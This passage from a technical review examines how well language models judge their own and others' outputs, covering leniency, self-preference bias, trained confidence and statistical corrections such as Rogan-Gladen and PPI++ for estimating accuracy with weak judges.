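*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested more directly whether a model judges worse where it can't do the task itself. The study used OpenAI o3's answers to 500 hard prompts. Gemini 3 Flash made four versions of each answer, planting an error by reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or flipping a logical condition.

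Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without a simulated user's comment. Gemini 3 Flash, which had planted the errors itself in an earlier conversation, fixed 86.3% of them without the comment and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without the comment and 77.9% with it.

For the judging test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only the one written with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the fixed version in 87.7% of the pairs where it had fixed the same error without feedback, and in 72.2% of the pairs where it had needed feedback to fix it.

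The drop of 15.5 points fits the idea that a model judges poorly where it lacks knowledge, but those errors may be harder for any judge to spot. Having a different model judge the same two groups of pairs would control for this. The group where Gemini needed feedback contains at most 205 pairs, so the 72.2% figure is fairly uncertain.

Even 72.2% is well above chance. Gemini could often recognise a repair that it hadn't been able to make, which is a generation-verification gap. But Qwen made the repairs, so the result is only indirect evidence about self-evaluation. When each model judged its own revisions, Gemini did about as well as a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Qwen struggled to pick the fixed version.

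Another result in the study is probably less bad for judges than it looks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it preferred the one that fixed the error in only 54.6% of the relevant pairs. The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a failure, and it did so in 35% of all comparisons of these revisions. If ties were as common in the relevant pairs, a judge that chose at random in the rest would be right about a third of the time overall. The judge's success rate in real conversations was 34%, but the reference verdicts there are doubtful because they came from a model whose agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

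One result in *Do Before You Judge* seems to show a much larger effect of missing knowledge. Eleven models judged answers from three weaker ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the judges' F1 scores were 0.86 to 0.91 on questions they could answer themselves and 0.33 to 0.55 on questions they couldn't.

Most of this difference could come from the base rate, the share p of answers that are correct. The weaker models will usually fail on questions that a stronger one gets wrong, and F1 falls when few answers are correct. A judge that accepts every answer has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.89 when 80% are correct and 0.40 when 25% are.

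The link between answering a question correctly and correctly judging an answer to it becomes weak once the analysis controls for whether the judged answer was correct. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset, and never above 0.5. Missing knowledge matters, but the judges also had a strong tendency to accept answers. On average, the share of answers they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

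### Accepting nearly everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this habit in feedback on beginners' code. Fourteen models commented on 366 faulty Python programs, then judged their own and each other's comments. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, and the labelling for five of those six took about 200 hours.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge exactly at these two limits has a J of 0.21. Raw agreement hides its failure to reject invalid comments, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. This judge would agree with the experts 91% of the time, and a judge that accepted every comment would agree 92.5% of the time.

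Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest share of any judge, and accepted 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share. Its J is 0.37, well above that of a typical judge in the study, even though its raw agreement would be only about 82%. Jain and colleagues, however, present it as another excellent generator that struggles as a judge.

Gemini may not have been better at telling valid comments from invalid ones, however. It may just have been stricter. Type 2 d′, which allows for strictness if confidence follows two equally wide bell curves, gives almost the same value for both:

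judge at the limits: z(0.96) − z(0.75) ≈ 1.08

Gemini 2.5 Pro: z(0.838) − z(0.465) ≈ 1.07

On the same bell-curve assumption, a d′ of 1.08 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78, and a stricter cut-off could raise J from 0.21 to about 0.41. The lenient judges may therefore have had much more information than their verdicts showed. The assumption often fails for language models, so this conclusion would need testing with graded scores.

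Leniency can also be rational if the aim is to agree with the experts as often as possible. When 92.5% of the comments are valid, a judge with this d′ would maximise raw agreement by rejecting only about 4% of the invalid ones. A model trained or tuned for raw agreement on mostly correct work could therefore learn to accept nearly everything.

Davidson and colleagues found another possible source. After their models had learned a fact, the researchers trained them on a changed version of it. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. The training text included the new fact but no statement that the old one was false. Ordinary text rarely includes such statements either, so training on it may teach models what to accept better than what to reject.

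### Attempts to make judges stricter

Jain and colleagues first tried combining the 14 judges. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because judges that individually accept nearly everything also do so as a group. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected worked better, with a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 30.9%. That gives a J of 0.26, still lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's alone. They also needed labels to find that four was the best threshold.

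The main goal was to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. The majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points. Unusable verdicts made up 9.7% of the total, and repairing many of them reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. The four-vote rule was off by at most 2.8 points. Errors of 4.8 and 2.8 points are less impressive than they sound, because the true shares for the six labelled models all lay between 86.5% and 95.4%, and guessing 91% for every model would be off by at most 4.5 points. A statistical correction based on labels for five models did best, with a largest error of 1.2 points.

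*Do Before You Judge* gave the judge its own answer to the question as a reference. On MMLU-Pro, this improved the verdicts of models that could answer more than half of the questions themselves. This method doesn't carry over to self-evaluation, because the reference would be the answer under review. Using a newly sampled answer instead would amount to self-consistency, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

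Prompting a judge to be strict can also fail, as it did when GPT-5.2-Codex adversarially reviewed its own patches. When a judge ranks outputs usefully and only its cut-off is wrong, it is safer to set the cut-off using labelled examples.

### Self-preference and real quality

A model that scores its own outputs above other models' may be biased, or its outputs may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two by comparing outputs that humans rated equally. Leaving out adjustments for the rating criterion and for related models, their regression is

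judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (only for the judge's own outputs) + error

β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and γ is the extra credit it gives itself. In one of their illustrations, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If two outputs both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's output 0.40 and its own 0.65.

Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged all 5,364 answers on up to six criteria, such as helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. Three trained people also rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers by around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. This bias is small, but it is about as large as the difference in quality between the two models, so it could change which one ranks higher. Llama 3 8B judged its own answers more harshly than others', especially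 for faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family.

Noise in the human scores could produce part of this pattern, because the regression would then correct for only some of the real differences in quality and leave the rest in γ. Strong models would seem to favour themselves, and weak ones would seem too harsh on themselves. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise can inflate their estimates, but two findings suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. Using other models' average scores as the reference gave similar results, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave extra credit to Claude v2, a much older and weaker relative.

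### Self-preference and plain uncertainty

Other studies measured self-preference only in cases where the judge's own answer was worse, so that real quality couldn't justify a vote for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a flaw in this measure. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers to it is better, whoever wrote them. A judge that guessed would vote for its own wrong answer half the time, and the measure would count each of those votes as self-preference.

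The control replaces the judge's losing answer with another model's answer that lost to the same competitor, and the judge compares this substitute with the competitor. Self-preference is the judge's average probability of voting for its own losing answer minus its average probability of voting for the substitute.

Here are five of the results. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

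| Judge and task | Cases | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 2,261 | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 129 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

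Roytburg and colleagues conclude that, on average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control, while uncertainty explains the other 89.6%. Half of the experiments no longer showed a significant effect. (The abstract seems to attribute the 89.6% to the cases that stayed significant, which contradicts both the introduction and the detailed results.)

The reduction in self-preference varied widely between judges. The 89.6% figure matches the mean reduction over 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the GPT models' news summaries. A judge that preferred the substitute counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which partly cancels the self-preference of others. Capping these reductions at 100% would leave about 15% of the self-preference instead of 10%. More importantly, the remaining self-preference is concentrated in certain models and tasks. On MMLU, it was large for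 several of the bigger models, though the samples were small.

Even this remainder may not come from a model recognising its own writing. When the substitute contains a different mistake, a judge might prefer its own wrong answer because it judges that answer correct. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer, and found similar but noisier results. When they had the judges reason before voting, self-preference fell in some cases and rose in others, especially for Qwen models.

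### Outputs that hardly differ

A judge can also look weak because there is little for it to detect. Suppose its score is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then

r = s / √(s² + 1)

where s is the standard deviation of quality. If quality varies widely (s = 2), r is 0.89. For the same judge, r drops to 0.45 if s is 0.5, and to 0.10 if s is 0.1. This may be part of the reason why correlations are lower among responses to the same prompt, which often resemble each other.

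The generation-verification gap shrinks in the same way. In the earlier example, a judge with a J of 0.4 gained 13 points when 60% of the answers were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it gains only 2 points when 95% are correct. The smaller gain still removes a larger share of the errors, 43% compared with 32%. Song and colleagues introduced the relative gap for this reason, but they also note that a very accurate model's errors are likely to be subtle. A real judge's specificity might therefore fall as accuracy rises.

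Human raters can look just as poor on such material. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, averaged only 0.28. When nearly every answer scores high, raters agree often but have few real differences to detect. A model judge with a low correlation on these answers therefore isn't necessarily worse than a person.

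Training can also narrow the range. Song and colleagues repeatedly had models filter their own answers, then trained them on the ones that were left. After a few rounds the gap had fallen to about zero, and the answers had become less diverse. The gap probably fell both because the answers differed less and because the errors that survived filtering were the ones the judge couldn't detect. To tell these causes apart, one could give the judge the model's answers from before the training. If it still separates good answers from bad as well as it did before, its ability hasn't changed.

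### Is the information missing or only unexpressed?

A model's verdict on its output doesn't always reflect the information the model has about that output's quality. Phalod found that some models' answer probabilities predicted correctness better than their self-checks did. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, some medium-sized models, including Llama 3 8B, gained nothing from their own verdicts when they only labelled each answer "correct" or "incorrect". The medium and large models always gained something when they reasoned before giving a verdict. But reasoning may do more than express information the model already has, because it lets the model solve the problem again.

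*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* claims that most of the ability exists before any special training. Its method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, used only 160 training prompts. The model answers a prompt and predicts the five scores that GPT-5.4 will give the answer. In the first phase, the model earns a reward for good answers and accurate predictions. In the second, it trains directly on GPT-5.4's real scores, without changing the text of the answers. The two phases alternate 15 times.

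Scores run from 0 to 9, and the paper measures accuracy as (1 − average error / 9)². Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on a validation set was 0.63 before training and 0.73 after. The paper calls the starting value well above random guessing, but random guessing is too easy a baseline. If GPT-5.4's scores cluster around a typical value, predicting that value every time would also do well. Giving the same five scores every time would match the untrained model's accuracy if those scores were off by about 1.8 points on average, and the trained model's if they were off by about 1.3.

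The paper's other evidence has the same weakness. GPT-5.4's score was among the untrained model's five most likely digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five random digits. But a fixed list of the five most common scores could also easily beat 50%. The trained model's predictions stayed accurate for answers with unusually low or high scores. This is better evidence that the training improved discrimination, because a model that always predicted the middle would be inaccurate on those answers.

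The gains carried over to three other sets of prompts and to two judges not used in the training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the WildBench prompts, for example, the measure rose from 0.43 to 0.56 with Claude as the judge. So the model learned more than GPT-5.4's particular scoring preferences. But the study used no human scores or answer keys, so it supports only the claim that a little training helps a model predict how other models will score its work.

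### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training against an answer key avoids that problem. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* describes RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues (2026), which has a model state its confidence along with its answer and adds a Brier term to the reward. If both terms have equal weight,

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the model earns the most on average by stating exactly p. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model has no reason to give wrong answers that it can confidently call wrong. Without the outcome term, it would have one, because a wrong answer with 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score.

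The Brier term also rewards discrimination. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence has an average loss of 0.16 per answer. If it can tell which half of the questions it always gets right and which half it gets right 60% of the time, and states 100% and 60% accordingly, its average loss falls to 0.12. However, the reward can only teach the model to express differences that it can detect.

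The evidence on how the method transfers comes from *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, which trained an adapted version to predict GPT-5.4's scores instead of correctness. This version used about 5,000 prompts and improved predictions on all three of the other sets, but by less than Self-Evaluation Elicitation, which needed only 160 prompts. On WildBench, the measure rose from 0.50 to 0.54, compared with 0.61 for Self-Evaluation Elicitation. We can infer little from this about how well confidence trained on mathematics, for example, would predict correctness in medicine.

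### What carries over to new topics

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, provide the clearest test of that kind of transfer. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy, defined as the probability a model gives to the correct option, on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The prediction came from a simple read-out of the model's internal activity before it answered.

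Before training, the models' stated percentages had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of training. Some of the improvement may come from using a read-out instead of asking for a percentage.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was following. One candidate was accuracy itself. The other was output consistency, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct. For a question with M options,

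consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities / log M

If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical topics it hadn't trained on, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. In general, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

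The model therefore seems to learn two things from the training. One is how well it does on particular kinds of question, which helps only on similar ones. The other is how to report how settled its answer is, which works on any topic. Consistency can be a useful guide to correctness, as the 0.81 suggests, but anyone with access to the option probabilities can calculate it without training the model. The predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia was similarly uneven on new tasks.

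None of these predictions can help choose between several answers to the same question, because the model makes them before it answers. The same limitation applies to *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, where models say in a separate conversation whether they know the answer.

Trained confidence is least reliable for errors the model makes consistently. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B often gave almost all its probability to the same wrong option, so its true accuracy on those questions was close to zero. Its trained confidence never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, and was often far higher. Yax and colleagues suggest that a firmly held false belief may produce the same internal signal as a true one. If so, training on one topic won't reveal such errors on another, and finding them will require labelled examples from the new topic or another outside source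 of truth.

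## Estimating true accuracy with a weak judge

A judge too weak to pick out individual mistakes might still help estimate how often a model is right overall. A developer could label 200 answers by hand, have the judge grade another 10,000, and combine the two. How much the 10,000 verdicts add depends mainly on J.

### Why the accepted share is misleading

The equation given earlier for the share of outputs a judge accepts can also be written as the sum of the correct outputs it rightly accepts and the incorrect ones it wrongly accepts:

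accepted share = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.2 has a J of 0.1. If the model is right half the time, this judge accepts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85% of its answers. Using the judge's acceptance rate as an estimate of the model's accuracy would therefore give 85% instead of the true 50%.

The bias can go either way, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out. The accepted share equals the true accuracy at only one point:

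(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

For the judge above, this is 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%. The judge overrates models that are less accurate than that and underrates models that are more accurate. Labelling more outputs with the same judge doesn't reduce this bias.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for accuracy gives

accuracy = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / J

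Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues propose using it for model judges and estimating the sensitivity and specificity from a labelled set. In the example, (0.85 + 0.2 − 1) / 0.1 gives the true accuracy, 50%.

The weakness of this method is that dividing by a small J magnifies errors. As true accuracy goes from 0% to 100%, this judge's accepted share only rises from 80% to 90%, so an error in the accepted share becomes an error ten times as large in the accuracy estimate. At a true accuracy of 50%, the judge should accept 85% of answers. If it happened to accept 87% of a sample, the estimate would be 70%, and if it accepted 83%, the estimate would be 30%. An error of 2 points is ordinary sampling noise, equal to the 95% margin on about 1,200 graded answers. With a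 J of 0.7, the same error would move the estimate by only about 3 points. With a J of 0, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

Grading more answers is an easy way to remove this source of error, but it doesn't correct errors in the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity estimated from the labelled set were 0.22 instead of 0.20, the accuracy estimate would be 58%. At 0.18, it would be about 38%.

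### How wide the interval is

Lee and colleagues build an interval that covers both sources of error. Before small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

√[a(1 − a) / n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J

where a is the accepted share among n graded outputs, θ is the estimated accuracy, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs in the labelled set. For a 95% interval, they add one imaginary acceptance and one rejection to each labelled group, and about two of each to the graded outputs, which keeps the interval honest when a group is small. They also shift its centre slightly and cut it off at 0 and 1.

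Suppose the judge with a J of 0.1 grades 10,000 answers, and the labelled set contains 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones. The standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 99%. The interval is valid, but it covers nearly every possible accuracy, so the judge's grades add almost no information.

In simulations with a better judge (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7), 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels, the interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw accepted share almost never did. Lee and colleagues also estimated how often each of six chatbots won comparisons in Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

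Choosing which outputs to label can narrow the interval somewhat. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then setting the ratio of incorrect to correct outputs to m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/a − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)], where a is the share of outputs the judge accepts. This formula assumes a nearly perfect judge. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that accepts half of all answers, it gives 1.7 incorrect outputs for each correct one, whereas minimising the standard error directly gives about 3.1. Using 1.7 instead of 3.1 widens the interval by only about 3%.

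A developer with 200 labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of labelled answers that are correct. Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction has a smaller variance than this simpler estimate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge can grade unlimited outputs, J has to be above 0.71. At 0.71, the two variances are equal for a model that is right half the time, and the correction's is larger for any other model. At 0.8, the correction has the smaller variance if the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%.

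None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test of instruction following. Most of the self-evaluation results in earlier sections are far below a J of 0.71.

### Starting from the labels

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the labelled set only to measure the judge. If the labelled answers are a random sample, they also show directly how often the model is right. Prediction-powered inference starts from that direct estimate and uses the judge to adjust it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the version that matters here:

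estimate = accuracy in the labelled set + λ × (share accepted among unlabelled outputs − share accepted in the labelled set)

If the judge accepts more of the unlabelled outputs than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample was probably a little worse than average, so the estimate goes up. The weight λ decides how far. When the judge has graded far more outputs than people have labelled, the best weight is

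λ = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × J / [a × (1 − a)]

so λ goes to zero with J. For the judge with a J of 0.1 in the running example, λ is about 0.2. An error of 2 points in the accepted share then moves the estimate by 0.4 points instead of 20.

The table compares the methods for a model that is right half the time, with 200 labels and 10,000 graded answers. The margins come from the standard formulas, assuming the developer knows the best λ.

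| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.1 | ±6.9 points | ±49 points | ±6.9 points |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.4 | ±6.9 points | ±14 points | ±6.2 points |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.7 | ±6.9 points | ±7.1 points | ±5.0 points |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.9 | ±6.9 points | ±3.5 points | ±3.1 points |

With PPI++, a nearly uninformative judge neither improves nor worsens the estimate. The judge with a J of 0.7 narrows the PPI++ margin of error by more than a quarter, though it provides no gain with the Rogan-Gladen correction.

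Angelopoulos and colleagues claim that their intervals "always improve" on those from labels alone. The proof is for large samples, and Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that the claim fails for small ones. A developer doesn't know the best λ and has to estimate it from the same few labels, which adds noise. If scores and quality follow normal distributions, PPI++ beats labels alone only when their correlation exceeds

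1 / √(n − 2)

where n is the number of labels. The threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. In the running example, the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.14 with correctness, so by this rule it would start to help at a little over 50 labels.

In the same normal case, including a useless judge multiplies the variance by only 1 + 1/(n − 1), an increase of about 5% with 20 labels and 0.5% with 200. Using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the interval is a more serious problem, because it tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the labels in half, choosing λ on one half and computing the estimate on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. This raises the threshold slightly, to 0.10 with 200 labels.

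PPI++ also has a stricter requirement than the Rogan-Gladen correction. The labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 75% of the labelled answers are correct but only 50% of the new ones are. The judge accepts 75% of the labelled answers, so its bias there happens to be zero. It accepts 60% of the new answers, so prediction-powered inference with a λ of 1 gives an estimate of 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), which is the correct 50%.

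Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction for this reason. It works with a balanced labelled set, or one from last month, as long as the judge's acceptance rates for correct and for incorrect answers haven't changed. The next study suggests that these rates often change.

### Borrowing another model's labels

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when a developer measures a judge on one model's answers and applies the result to another's. Two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged each response after Fiedler removed the final answer letter. Fiedler used a random third of the questions as the labelled set (430 in mathematics and 239 in biology) and the rest as the test set.

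| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3's answers | J for Qwen's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.397 (0.297 to 0.494) | 0.516 (0.418 to 0.612) | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.642 (0.551 to 0.728) | 0.671 (0.582 to 0.759) | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.094 (−0.056 to 0.247) | 0.382 (0.276 to 0.494) | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
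| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.181 (0.027 to 0.340) | 0.528 (0.415 to 0.639) | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

In biology, Mistral Large's judgements were nearly uninformative about Gemma 3's answers but moderately informative about Qwen's. Gemma 4's judgements were slightly more informative about both and showed the same gap, even though Gemma 3 is its predecessor.

Fiedler then estimated how much more accurate Gemma 3 was than Qwen. The next table gives the estimates with their 95% intervals.

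| Method | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.003 | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw verdicts | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.038 (−0.070 to −0.007) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
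| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.037 (−0.176 to 0.081) | −0.008 (−0.086 to 0.072) | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as with Qwen's alone | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) | −0.008 (−0.083 to 0.060) | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | +0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | −0.007 (−0.050 to 0.034) | −0.004 (−0.044 to 0.037) | +0.142 (0.090 to 0.195) | +0.133 (0.082 to 0.185) |

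Gemma 3 was almost 5 points better than Qwen in biology. With Qwen's labels and Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, and the interval included only values where Gemma was worse.

The algebra explains why. When both models share one pair of error rates, the specificity cancels out, and the corrected difference is

(Gemma 3's accepted share − Qwen's accepted share) / J

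The correction divides the raw difference (here −0.127) by J (here about 0.38), so it can't change the sign unless the judge is worse than chance. If the raw difference has the wrong sign, the correction makes the error larger. It also widens the interval by about the same factor, so the wrong result stays statistically significant.

Fiedler derives the bias that borrowed labels introduce into one model's estimated accuracy:

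bias = [accuracy × difference in sensitivity − (1 − accuracy) × difference in specificity] / J

The differences are the judge's rates on the model of interest minus its rates on the model that supplied the labels, and J also belongs to the latter. For Gemma 3 in biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, this gives

(0.766 × −0.242 − 0.234 × −0.047) / 0.382 ≈ −0.46

The formula therefore predicts an estimate of about 31% for a model that is right 77% of the time. The actual estimate was 24%.

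Most of this bias comes from sensitivity. Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, but only 1% to 3% of Qwen's. The set-up may be partly responsible, because Fiedler asked the judges whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer, while the ground truth recorded only whether the final letter was right. A judge that rejected a thin or faulty argument for the right letter was therefore counted as wrong. If Gemma 3 often gave such arguments in biology, its low J would reflect the mismatch between these two criteria more than the judges' ability.

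PPI++ got the direction right in biology, but its estimates were 9 to 10 points too high, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. It seems likely that Gemma 3 happened to do better on the random third of the questions that was labelled than on the rest. All four estimates used those labels, which would explain why they were wrong by similar amounts. Fiedler instead treats the errors as a sign of how poor the judges were, but a weak judge can hardly bias PPI++, because the method then relies mostly on the labelled answers.

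The mathematics results show that checking whether J differs between the models is not a reliable safeguard. For both judges, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead when the two models were practically equal.

Fiedler also ran the test on law and engineering questions. In law, Gemma 3 was right 33% of the time, but the judge, Mistral Large, accepted 72% of its answers. The judge overrated Qwen by nearly the same amount, so the raw difference between the two models was still almost exactly right. Someone who checked only that difference would have concluded that the judge was reliable.

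Fiedler recommends that anyone reporting results from a model judge should:

- say whether the figures are raw or corrected, and by which method;
- treat one model's accuracy and the difference between two models as separate problems;
- state how many labels they used, and whether the models shared them;
- give intervals, and say which sources of randomness they cover;
- report sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals;
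- report how much J differs between the models, with an interval;
- make a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models, instead of picking the method with the most favourable result.

Borrowed labels are even riskier when a model grades its own answers. Each new version changes both the judge and the answers, so there is little reason to expect the old error rates to hold, and each version needs its own labelled set.

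### How many labels a judge can save

Even with fresh labels and the best method, there is a limit to what a judge's verdicts can add. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, express it through ρ, the correlation between the judge's yes/no verdicts and correctness. They prove that no unbiased method can get more out of n labels plus any number of verdicts than one would get from

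n / (1 − ρ²)

labels alone. PPI++ with the best λ reaches this limit. In terms of the judge's error rates,

ρ² = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × J² / [a × (1 − a)]

Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's raw agreement with the ground truth is at least 50% but no higher than the accuracy of the model it judges. Using the judge's verdicts can then reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by at most half.

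Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and the judge's verdict is right on at most 80 of them, so it makes at least 20 errors. If it catches 15 of the 20 wrong answers, it misses 5, and its other errors, at least 15, must be rejections of correct answers. However many wrong answers it catches, at least half of its rejections are false alarms. In the best case, it catches all 20 wrong answers and rejects 20 correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.375, and 100 labels used with the judge are as informative as 160 without it, a gain of 1.6 times. By the same reasoning, the gain is never more than twice the model's accuracy, so it comes close to 2 only for models that are almost always right.

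The theorem's condition is easy to meet. A judge that accepts everything agrees with the ground truth exactly as often as the model is right, so the condition covers every judge whose raw agreement is at least 50% but no higher than that judge's. Many of the lenient judges in the previous section meet it, as does Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge of programming feedback in the study by Jain and colleagues. By the formula above, Gemini's verdicts would save about 6% of the labels.

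A model judging itself will often be in the same position. Suppose it checks its multiple-choice answers by answering each question again and seeing whether the answers match. If they always match, it accepts everything, so J is 0 and it saves no labels. To save more than half the labels, it has to be better at checking than at answering, which is the generation-verification gap again. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge making a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of the labels by at most 2/ε. A judge making half as many mistakes could therefore multiply it by at most 4, saving up to three quarters of the labels.

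A judge may save no labels even if the share of answers it accepts equals the model's true accuracy. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of its answers at random, the judge's figure is correct, but nobody could know that without labels.

The proof assumes yes/no verdicts, outputs chosen at random for labelling, and a method that doesn't use the content of the questions. Relaxing these assumptions doesn't seem to help much. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for PPI++ with graded confidence. They also found that sampling separately from different groups of questions rarely did better than a factor of 2 for the strongest models.

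They also calculated the best possible factor on real data. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, it stayed below 2 except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended instructions, it stayed below 2 for all six models when GPT-4 was the judge. Newer judges make fewer mistakes, but so do the models they judge, and the theorem depends on how the judge's accuracy compares with the model's.

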